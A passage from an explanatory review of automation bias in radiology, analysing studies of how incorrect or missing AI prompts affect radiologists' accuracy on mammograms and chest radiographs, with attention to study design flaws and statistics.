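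Radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice far less often than one might expect from the Cologne figures. Part of the difference arises because Dratsch and colleagues counted every incorrect grade, whether or not it matched the AI's suggestion, while Pesapane and colleagues counted only moves to or towards the AI's category. The six radiologists in Milan also specialised in breast imaging, whereas 22 of the 27 in Cologne belonged to groups that averaged 13 months of mammography experience or less. The Cologne experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have made its radiologists trust the AI more.

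### How far to credit the heatmap

Adding a heatmap roughly halved both rates. The least experienced radiologists improved most in absolute terms, following the altered category in 20.0% of AI-first readings with the heatmap, down from 41.7% without it. The two most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. On the unaltered examinations, radiologists were 90.1% accurate with the AI and heatmap, about 4 points above their unaided accuracy.

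The order of the sessions makes these improvements hard to interpret. The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists were seeing each examination for the third time. They had also completed a session in which 30% of the AI's categories were wrong, and some may have started to trust it less. Either familiarity with the examinations or lower trust in the AI would reduce the number of wrong categories they followed, even if the heatmap had no effect. A crossover design would have separated the heatmap's effect from that of practice.

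The drop to 18% or 17% in the raw counts probably overstates the heatmap's effect, because the statistical model gives a smaller one. In AI-first readings, the adjusted odds of following a wrong category were 0.56 times as high with the heatmap as without it (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, that ratio gives about 24%, a reduction of a third. The adjusted ratio for AI-second readings, 0.61, also gives a rate of about 24%.

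The heatmaps may also have helped radiologists notice wrong categories more than a real system's heatmaps would. The researchers produced them from the neural network's own analysis, with a technique called Grad-CAM. If the researchers altered the category but left the heatmap the same, the two could contradict each other. A radiologist might see a strongly highlighted mass next to a category of probably benign and conclude that something was wrong. When a real system makes a mistake, its category and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and may well agree.

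The Cologne radiologists also had a heatmap available, but most of their grades were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment had no comparison without a heatmap, so it doesn't show whether the heatmap helped. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the Milan researchers suggest several reasons why some errors persisted in their own study, including that radiologists may misread the coloured patterns or give too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence.

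Neither experiment resembles screening in how often the AI was wrong, and half of the Milan examinations showed cancer, compared with perhaps one in a hundred or fewer in a screening clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a higher proportion of cancers can unconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls an image suspicious. A category that is one step too high is easier to believe when half the women have cancer than in screening, where nearly every woman is healthy and a category one step too low better fits what the radiologist expects. The balance between false alarms and missed cancers could therefore be quite different in a clinic. The Milan researchers present their rates as evidence that the bias exists and can be changed, not as estimates of how often it occurs in practice.

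### When one category matters to the patient

Both experiments count a wrong category as an error wherever it falls on the scale. The table shows what each one-step error would usually mean for the patient.

| Boundary | One category too high | One category too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Routine screening continues | Routine screening continues |
| 2 and 3 | An extra examination some months later | No early follow-up of a finding that needed it |
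| 3 and 4 | A biopsy in place of a repeat examination | A repeat examination in place of a biopsy |
| 4 and 5 | A biopsy either way | A biopsy either way |

Confusing categories 4 and 5 seldom affects the next step, which is usually a biopsy, but it can affect how doctors interpret the result. When a biopsy of a category 5 lesion finds no cancer, doctors usually suspect that the needle missed the cancer and take more tissue. They may accept the same result more readily for a lesion graded 4.

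The boundary between categories 3 and 4 matters most, because a cancer that the radiologist downgrades from 4 to 3 may grow for some months before the repeat examination. In a screening programme where readers decide only whether to recall the woman, the only boundary that matters is the programme's threshold for recall.

The 36.1% in the Milan study therefore measures how often radiologists followed the altered category in AI-first readings (65 of 180), not how many patients would have been harmed. If those 65 readings were spread evenly over the four boundaries, about 16 of them, or 9% of the 180, would have crossed between 3 and 4, and about half of the 65 would have made no immediate difference to the woman's care. The real spread could be better or worse. Because the set had so many cancers, many of the true categories were presumably 4 or 5, where a woman would often still have a biopsy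 after a one-step change.

The Cologne accuracy figures have the same limitation. Grading a category 1 breast as 2 lowered a radiologist's accuracy as much as grading a cancer as benign, so an inexperienced group that got 80% of its grades wrong would not have mismanaged 80% of those women.

Scoring the category alone can also understate the harm, because a radiologist may choose the right category and then the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had identified the true BI-RADS category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

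## Missed cancers when AI leaves a lesion unmarked

The radiologists in Cologne and Milan always had a suggested category to accept or reject. When detection software leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has no wrong answer to examine and has to find the cancer without help, even though the lack of a mark suggests that there is nothing to find.

### Two routes to a miss

A reader may never look at an unmarked cancer, either because an image without prompts seems to need only a quick check or because prompts elsewhere take up the time. Another reader may look at the cancer and suspect a mass, but decide it is normal tissue because the software hasn't marked it. Telling readers to search the whole breast would help only the first.

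Eye tracking can help distinguish readers who miss a lesion because they never look at it from those who see it and dismiss it. A camera follows the reader's gaze, which jumps from point to point and takes in detail during the pauses, called fixations. Researchers usually call a miss a search error if the gaze never came near the lesion, and a recognition error if it rested there only briefly. They call it a decision error if the gaze stayed long enough, often about a second, that the reader probably saw something and rejected it. If readers look less carefully where the AI leaves no prompt, search errors should increase when they use it. If they instead dismiss what they see because there is no prompt, decision errors should increase, and the path of the gaze may barely change.

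A reader's gaze doesn't show for certain whether they noticed a lesion, because people can look directly at something without noticing it and can notice something from the corner of an eye. A long look also doesn't show why the reader rejected the lesion. It is therefore most useful to compare the same reader's gaze on the same lesion with and without the AI.

### Twenty cancers that CAD missed

The first clear evidence of omission in mammography came from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), although the study had a different aim. It followed up a British trial of a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker, in which prompts had made no significant difference to the average sensitivity or specificity of 50 readers. The researchers wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the program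 fails, but the program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers. They therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed.

Twenty readers from the trial interpreted the new set with CAD. Their sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for aided reading in the trial. The researchers couldn't tell whether the prompts or the difficulty of the cancers caused the difference, so they recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without CAD. The table shows the share of correct decisions about whether to recall the woman.

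| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a prompt on the cancer | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| 11 cancers with prompts only elsewhere | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 9 cancers with no prompts at all | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| 12 normal cases with prompts | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| 18 normal cases with no prompts | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

The largest drop, from 46% to 21%, applies only to the nine cancers on mammograms with no prompts anywhere. Across all 20 cancers the program missed, the weighted averages are about 57% without CAD and 39% with it, a drop of 18 points.

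Six senior readers re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six raises accuracy on the cancers without prompts to 54% unaided and 33% with CAD, which still leaves a gap of 21 points.

A more serious problem is that the two groups of readers may have differed from the start. The researchers planned the unaided group only after seeing the first results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers had a correct prompt, where CAD should have helped. A group that was more reluctant to recall women would produce the same pattern. Subtracting 9 points as a rough allowance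 for that reluctance leaves a loss of 16 points on the cancers with no prompts and only 4 on those with prompts elsewhere. If the correct prompts did help, the groups differed by more than 9 points and the remaining losses are even smaller.

Even with that allowance, readers did worst when the mammogram had no prompts, and they had a reason to find such mammograms reassuring. The program placed about two prompts on the average case, so a mammogram without any stood out. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial included between 6 and 11 normal cases without prompts, but only one or two cancers without them. A reader who had learned from those sets would put the chance of cancer on an unmarked mammogram somewhere between 8% and 25%, compared with 33% for all cases in the trial. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms (33%) showed cancer, and nobody had warned the readers. Of the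 ten readers who later returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues consider two explanations for the missed cancers plausible. Readers may have paid less attention to unmarked mammograms and stopped searching early, or they may have noticed an abnormality but decided not to recall the woman because CAD hadn't marked it. The earlier trial provides slight evidence for the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move towards not recalling the woman when they saw the case with CAD. They were apparently using CAD to help them judge findings they had already noticed. However, the researchers didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't say how often either behavior led to a missed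 cancer.

### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have studied the same problem with simpler images and many more trials. In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked volunteers' eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls. Some volunteers searched with marks from a simulated CAD system. When the marks indicated where the T might be, volunteers missed unmarked Ts more often than comparable Ts in searches without marks, and they looked at less of the display. In a second experiment, where the marks helped identify the target rather than locate it, volunteers again looked at less of the display but didn't miss significantly more unmarked targets.

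Cancers are much rarer in screening than targets are in most laboratory searches, and rarity causes misses even without AI. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) pasted a cancerous mass into normal mammograms and trained 24 non-radiologists to find it. The volunteers missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% did. A common explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching each image sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

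A second group of 24 volunteers then searched with a red box as a CAD prompt. Of 5,000 images, 100 contained the cancer. In 60 of these, the box surrounded the cancer; in 20 it was elsewhere on the image, and in the other 20 there was no box. Volunteers missed 5.6% of the boxed cancers, 14.8% when the box was elsewhere and 25.8% when there was no box.

Volunteers missed more cancers when an image had no box than when the box was in the wrong place, perhaps because a box anywhere made it more likely that the image contained a cancer. Images with a box had a 6.4% chance of containing one, while images without a box had a chance of about 0.5%, a quarter of the rate across all images. Volunteers took an average of 0.67 seconds to reject a normal image without a box, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without CAD, which suggests that they stopped searching sooner.

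The 25.8% and 10.2% figures come from different volunteers, and those who used CAD viewed five times as many images containing rare cancers, so boredom or practice could explain some of the increase in speed and misses. The volunteers had also learned to recognise only one type of cancer, which is easier and more repetitive than screening.

Kunar and colleagues then made the task more realistic by using four cancerous and four benign masses and asking volunteers to classify any mass they found. With rare targets and no CAD, volunteers missed 20.0% of cancers. With CAD, a new group missed 24.4% when the box was elsewhere and 16.3% when there was no box, so the extra misses on unmarked images disappeared. This group also reported a mass on 32.2% of the normal images without a box, compared with 13.1% in the experiment without CAD. They were much more willing to report a mass, which probably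 helped them find some of the unmarked cancers but also led to many false alarms.

The classification task also provides some of the best evidence that people can find a lesion and then dismiss it. When the software had boxed something else and volunteers still found the cancer, they called it cancer rather than benign only 60.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% when the image had no box. A radiologist who did the same in a screening clinic might not recall the woman, and her cancer would count as missed even though the radiologist had found it.

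The evidence is less clear on whether rarity affects trained readers as strongly. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's ordinary work over several months. Readers missed more of the cancers there than in a set where cancers were common. Other studies in clinical settings found little or no effect of prevalence.

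### Eye tracking in Nottingham

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested modern AI with readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme. Ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the cases first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The system scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any region that scored 10 or more.

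The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It wrongly marked 14 normal cases and correctly left six unmarked. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% unaided (10 cancers) to 39% with AI (between five and six). An experienced reader could find most of these cancers unaided, unlike the nine cancers without prompts in the CAD experiment, so the readers' accuracy had much further to fall.

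Their eye movements changed far less. On the same 14 cases, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI, about 6% fewer than the 0.47 they made without it. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without prompts, and the difference amounts to less than one fixation in a case of that length.

News reports disagree about which cases showed a second change, a drop in average fixation duration from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers that the AI missed, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the normal cases with false prompts. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. Going by the abstract, the only reported change in gaze on the missed cancers is the small drop in fixation rate.

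Pesapane, who led the Milan study of altered categories, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the drop in sensitivity and that the visual search itself contracted. The researchers also suggest that readers made less effort to search when the AI failed to mark the right area. But the median reader found 45% fewer of these cancers with the AI while making only 6% fewer fixations per second. If readers had reduced their search evenly across the breast, they would probably have missed far fewer cancers.

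The lost fixations could still have mattered if they would have landed on the cancer. An average over the whole mammogram can't show this, because it counts a fixation on normal tissue the same as one on the lesion. Measuring whether each reader looked at each unmarked cancer, and for how long, would show how many of the extra misses were search errors.

The misses may themselves have partly caused the lower fixation rate with the AI. Readers usually look back at a suspicious mass, check the second view and compare the other breast, but they have less to examine if they don't find the mass or dismiss it quickly. The study's readers found about twice as many of these cancers unaided in the first session, so they had more reason to keep looking then.

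The small change in gaze makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that many readers saw the cancers and dismissed them. The AI's design gave them a reason to do so. It marked anything that scored 10 or more out of 100, so a reader who noticed an unmarked mass could infer that it had scored below 10. That is much stronger reassurance than the absence of a mark from a system that marks only its most suspicious findings.

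All the readers worked unaided first, so something other than the AI might have made them less willing to recall women in the second session. They also had little experience using AI, and the study tested only one product. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the 32-point loss came from the repeat reading.

### A narrower search with better accuracy

A larger eye-tracking study found a greater change in visual search, along with a gain in accuracy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 examinations with and without AI. Half of the examinations had cancer. The share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of at least one fixation fell from 11.1% without AI to 9.5% with it, a relative reduction of about 14%. The time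 radiologists spent looking at the lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

The radiologists' overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. The radiologists took about 30 seconds per examination either way.

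The AI gave radiologists a risk category for the whole examination and showed its marks only when they clicked a button. The researchers suggest that radiologists began with their usual search while considering the category, then focused mainly on the marked regions after clicking (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). Gommers also thought that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025).

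Searching less of the breast is sensible if the AI marks nearly all the cancers, but it is dangerous for the few that the AI leaves unmarked, and an overall average can easily hide a loss on those. Suppose the AI missed five of the 75 cancers. The 12 radiologists would have read those five cancers 60 times in total, and a loss as large as the one in Nottingham would have meant about 19 fewer correct recalls. The radiologists made 50 more correct recalls with AI than without it (785 versus 735), but a loss of 19 on the unmarked cancers and a gain of 69 on the others would have produced the same total. The results of Gommers and colleagues are compatible with a large loss on unmarked cancers, a small one or none.

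Half of the women in this study had cancer, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening, according to an editorial by Wolfe that Hall describes. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of the examinations have good reason to keep looking when the AI marks nothing, but in a screening clinic, where hardly anyone has cancer, an unmarked mammogram confirms what they already expect.

### Missed cancers compared with false alarms

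Surprisingly, the Nottingham readers wrongly recalled fewer women when they could see the AI's false prompts. On the 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI.

In other studies, false marks have misled readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on scans where the AI had marked harmless variations. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The volunteers in Kunar and colleagues' more realistic task reported a mass on 47.0% of normal images with a false box and 32.2% of those with no box. Radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest radiographs also produced more false positives when the AI wrongly reported a cancer.

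One difference is that many of the Nottingham prompts may have had low scores. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed two prompts with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it for recall, but only two did with it. The study counts these prompts as false positives because they reached the display threshold of 10. A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 might reassure a reader who was already worried about the same tissue. If this is the explanation, specificity should have risen mainly on cases with low scores and fallen, or at least risen less, on those with high scores.

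The false prompts also fell on cases that the readers themselves found suspicious. Working alone, the median reader wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 women, so specificity could fall by at most 21 points but could rise by much more. Real AI tends to make its errors on such cases, which may be why these prompts did less harm than the sham AI's high categories in Cologne. But that can't be the whole explanation. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers without CAD correctly cleared 87% of the normal cases with false prompts, so the prompts could have lowered accuracy a lot, yet readers with CAD cleared 92%. The readers were used to seeing about two prompts per case and had probably learned to dismiss most of them.

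Experience is probably part of the reason too. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers rated falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 of 30 readings without AI and 14 of 30 with it. These are small samples, but the difference between the groups is large. The Nottingham readers were also very experienced. A false prompt shows such readers where to look, and they may recognise overlapping tissue or a harmless variation there. When a cancer is unmarked, their skill at judging findings helps only if they spot the cancer themselves. This could explain why the same ten readers dismissed many false prompts but missed so many unmarked cancers.

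The order of reading could also explain the rise in specificity. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more normal cases, whatever the AI showed. But Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern in readers who saw each case only once. Sensitivity was lower with CAD than without it, and specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without it, although the difference in specificity wasn't statistically significant. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, while the mean time for two readings of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The AI itself may therefore make readers more reluctant to recall women, which would partly explain both the higher specificity and the missed cancers in Nottingham.

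A general reluctance to recall would not explain the whole difference. The median reader's recall rate fell by 32 points on the unmarked cancers but by only 18 points on the normal cases with false prompts. The remaining 14 points could reflect whether a case had a prompt, though this estimate is rough because there were only 14 cases of each kind. The most likely reasons the false prompts did so little harm are that their scores were low and the cases already looked suspicious. Neither would protect readers from an AI that gives a high score to plainly normal tissue.

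The Nottingham researchers conclude that manufacturers should set their thresholds to leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers may dismiss false prompts. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of prompts, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. These aims conflict for a given algorithm, because a threshold that leaves fewer cancers unmarked also produces more prompts. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a mammography AI that detected 74.4% of cancers and flagged 14.0% of examinations when only its highest risk category counted as positive. Counting the intermediate category as well raised those figures to 94.0% and 41.8%.

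At about the British screening rate, 86 of 10,000 women would have cancer. The stricter setting would leave 22 of those cancers unflagged, and with a 32-point loss in detection, readers would miss about seven that they would have found without AI. The looser setting would leave five unflagged, and readers would miss one or two because the flag was absent, but they would have to examine almost 2,800 more flagged cases. An unflagged mammogram would also be more likely to be normal under the looser setting, so readers would have better reason to trust the missing flag, and their detection of the remaining unflagged cancers might fall by more than 32 points.

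## Wrong AI advice on chest radiographs

Many kinds of doctors read chest radiographs, and emergency physicians often have to act on one before a radiologist has seen it. Researchers have therefore tested both radiologists and other physicians with these images. Unlike in the Cologne mammogram experiment, they have shown the same image with correct advice to some physicians and wrong advice to others, and have compared radiologists' answers with and without advice.

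### The same image with right or wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant assessed eight chest radiographs online. From the start, each image came with a short clinical history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. For two randomly chosen radiographs, the advice gave a wrong diagnosis supported by plausible findings.

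Human experts had prepared all of the advice. Some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning system, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a record of performing as well as experts in the field.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, although each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. Their stated opinion of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow it when it is wrong.

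If wrong advice from a colleague misleads a physician as much as wrong advice from a computer, the harm isn't specific to AI. But Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the image themselves, whereas software can show them a diagnosis first. Software can also do this for every patient.

The same images appeared with right and wrong advice, so difficulty can't explain the 40-point difference, though it may explain part of the contrast in Cologne. Physicians said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and gave an alternative if they didn't. Anyone who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis was scored as correct, even if the alternative was also wrong. The 40 points therefore probably understate the sum of the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. There were no unaided readings, so we can't tell how much of that sum was loss.

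Among radiologists, 28% accepted the wrong advice both times and 28% rejected it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted it both times and 17% rejected it both times. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who always accepted it susceptible and those who never did critical, but two cases are too few to show that these are distinct types of people. By these figures, radiologists rejected wrong advice about half the time. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of it, chance alone would put a quarter of them in each group. The same calculation for the other physicians, who rejected about 38% of the wrong advice, gives 39% susceptible and 14% critical. The observed percentages are only slightly higher. This may be why none of the traits the researchers measured, including attitudes to AI and years in practice, predicted who would be susceptible.

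Wrong advice also made an especially large difference on two radiographs that involved known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the very top of the lungs. A physician who doesn't know to check those places has no observation of their own to weigh against the advice.

### Radiologists who had been right alone

An experiment at Rhode Island Hospital included readings without AI. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years' experience read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, at least a month apart, between September 2020 and January 2022. Half the radiographs showed a lung cancer. For each radiograph, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

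The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. The radiologists were told they were testing a different AI program each time, and that each program had an area under the curve above 0.85. In fact, the researchers had written the results themselves, and the same 12 were wrong in all three sessions. Four radiographs with cancer were labeled "Normal" and eight without cancer were labeled "Abnormal". One radiologist didn't fully believe the cover story, so the analysis covers only the other five.

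The table gives the error rates on those 12 radiographs, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Session | Missed cancers (4 radiographs) | False alarms (8 radiographs) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The conditional accuracy loss was therefore 18 to 30 points where the AI missed a cancer and 29 to 35 points where it raised a false alarm. In the later sessions, the radiologists followed the AI's errors of both kinds, missing more cancers and ordering more unnecessary CT scans. The unaided session always came first, but a gradual change in their habits can't easily explain both losses, because radiologists who had become readier to order scans would have missed fewer cancers.

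Working alone, the radiologists caught the four cancers in about 97% of readings, and false reassurance from the AI lowered that by at most 30 percentage points. On the eight false alarms, they were right in only 49% of readings when working alone, because they wanted an unnecessary CT scan in the rest. The AI's false alarms lowered that by 35 points when the result was kept and had no box. Relative to the radiologists' unaided accuracy, false alarms therefore lowered accuracy more than twice as much as false reassurance. This estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the unaided false-alarm rate runs from 19% to 82%.

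This is the reverse of the result in Nottingham, where experienced mammogram readers cleared more normal cases when the AI had wrongly marked them. The two studies differed in the decision readers had to make and in how the AI's output was displayed. The researchers in Rhode Island had told the radiologists that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and an unnecessary CT scan does much less harm than a missed lung cancer. The Nottingham prompts came with scores, some of them reassuringly low, whereas the word "Abnormal" doesn't show the software's level of confidence.

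### Saved results and boxes

The three AI sessions differed in only two respects. One was whether the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved or that they would not. Overruling a saved result leaves evidence of the disagreement, which could be awkward for the radiologist if the AI turns out to have been right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

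When the radiologists believed that the results would be deleted, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03) and missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%. Only the first drop was statistically significant. But five radiologists reading eight false-alarm images produce only 40 readings per session, so that drop amounts to about two readings. If exactly two readings had changed, chance alone would have moved both in the same direction half the time. The drop in missed cancers amounts to about one reading out of 20. The experiment makes it plausible that record-keeping has an effect, but it comes nowhere near establishing this. It may also have been a weak test, because the radiologists knew that no patient could sue over these readings.

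In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI result was "Abnormal". The AI had called four cancers normal, so those images had no box and looked the same as in the session in which results were kept without boxes. Even so, the rate at which radiologists missed these cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), or by two or three readings. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the other images and left them more for the images without one.

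Practice is at least as good an explanation. The box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading each image for the fourth time, and the heatmap session in Milan had the same weakness. If the box helped by giving radiologists a specific place to check, it should have helped most with false alarms, where they could look inside it and find no cancer. But the rate for false alarms fell by only 5.5 points, which wasn't significant. The order of the two sessions without a box varied between radiologists, so practice is less of a problem when comparing kept and deleted results. No session combined a box with a deleted result.

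### Errors that real systems make

The four cancers missed in Rhode Island were ones that radiologists reading alone almost never missed. Whether a real AI would overlook such cancers depends on how good it is, as an experiment in Seoul shows. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) had 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest radiographs, 60 of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally skilled groups, who read the images again with AI. One group used an AI system trained on a full dataset, and the other used a version trained on a tenth of it. The readers didn't know there were two versions.

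RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) gives each version's accuracy on easy, intermediate and hard radiographs in its figure captions. The percentages and their confidence intervals imply that 82 radiographs were easy, 20 intermediate and 18 hard.

| Difficulty | Radiographs | Errors by the fully trained AI | Errors by the weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82 | 0 | 4 |
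| Intermediate | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| Hard | 18 | 11 | 13 |

The fully trained AI made nearly all its errors on hard images and none on easy ones. A reader using it would seldom see errors like the false "Normal" results in Rhode Island, and its errors would lower the reader's accuracy less because readers are already less accurate on hard images. The weaker AI made twice as many errors, and most of the extra ones were on images of intermediate difficulty, which a reader is more likely to get right without AI.

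In one case, wrong AI output led a thoracic radiologist with 17 years' experience to reverse a correct read. The radiologist had first marked a mass in the upper right lung of a 65-year-old man as cancer. The weaker AI rated the radiograph normal, and the radiologist changed the answer to normal on the second reading. A CT scan showed a 3-centimetre mass, which proved to be an invasive cancer.

With the fully trained AI, the readers' area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82, the share of cancers they found rose from 53% to 63%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. With the weaker AI, their area under the curve stayed at 0.75, and neither sensitivity nor specificity improved. The senior researcher, Chang Min Park, concluded that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do.

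Even an AI that matches its readers on average can be useless to them, because it adds nothing on images they already read correctly and can mislead them on images it gets wrong. The captions imply that the weaker AI found 36 of the 63 cancers (57%), slightly more than the 53% that readers in the other, equally skilled group found alone. It was right on 92 radiographs and wrong on 28. If its readers gave as many correct answers with it as without it, which the unchanged area suggests but doesn't prove, a wrong output lowered their accuracy by about three times as much, on average, as a right one raised it.

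Readers changed their original answer to follow the fully trained AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%) and the weaker AI in 229 of 386 (59%). These totals presumably count the readings in which the AI disagreed with the first answer. Nobody had told the readers how good their version was, so they seem to have picked up some of the difference from its output alone. But they followed the weaker AI only 8 percentage points less, even though it was wrong twice as often. The rates include changes for better and for worse, so they don't show how many correct answers readers gave up to follow each version. Lee and colleagues also had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts.

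### False alarms from commercial products

Half of the patients in the Seoul and Rhode Island studies had cancer. Lemke and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1,200 consecutive patients who had chest radiographs at the Technical University of Munich, so common and rare findings appeared about as often as they do in that hospital's work. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read every case five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI products, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for pneumonia-like shadowing, fluid around the lungs, masses in the middle of the chest, collapsed lungs and nodules (EMJ, *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*).

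None of the products consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For fluid and nodules, several radiologist-product pairings were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Both findings are hard to rule out on a radiograph. A little fluid only blunts the corner at the base of the lung, and a nipple or the end of a rib can look like a nodule, so a radiologist who doubts the AI may not be able to tell from the image whether it is right.

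Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident with AI, and three read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Gaining confidence without accuracy is worrying in a junior radiologist, who might otherwise have asked a senior colleague. In some pairings the radiologists did ask for senior advice less often.

The fall in accuracy is an overall result for each pairing, so it doesn't measure the loss in cases where the product was wrong. Five radiologists, four products and five findings also gave 100 possible comparisons, some of which would probably show a fall by chance. The reference standard is also open to doubt, because the researchers relied on the final clinical reports, supplemented by CT where available. If a report left out a trace of fluid, a radiologist who agreed with the AI that it was there would have been scored as making a false positive.

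AI products can give radiologists many false alarms to accept. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, a 2026 study of health screening, three AI products working alone produced 65 to 147 false positives per 1,000 radiographs, compared with 2 per 1,000 for the human first readers. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, describes a test of lung cancer software from seven manufacturers on a cohort of 5,235, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* reports that specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, and that only 1.5% of the worst product's positive results were right. A radiologist would soon learn to ignore most of that product's alarms, so a product whose alarms are usually right may be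 more likely to mislead when it is wrong.

### How far wrong the AI was

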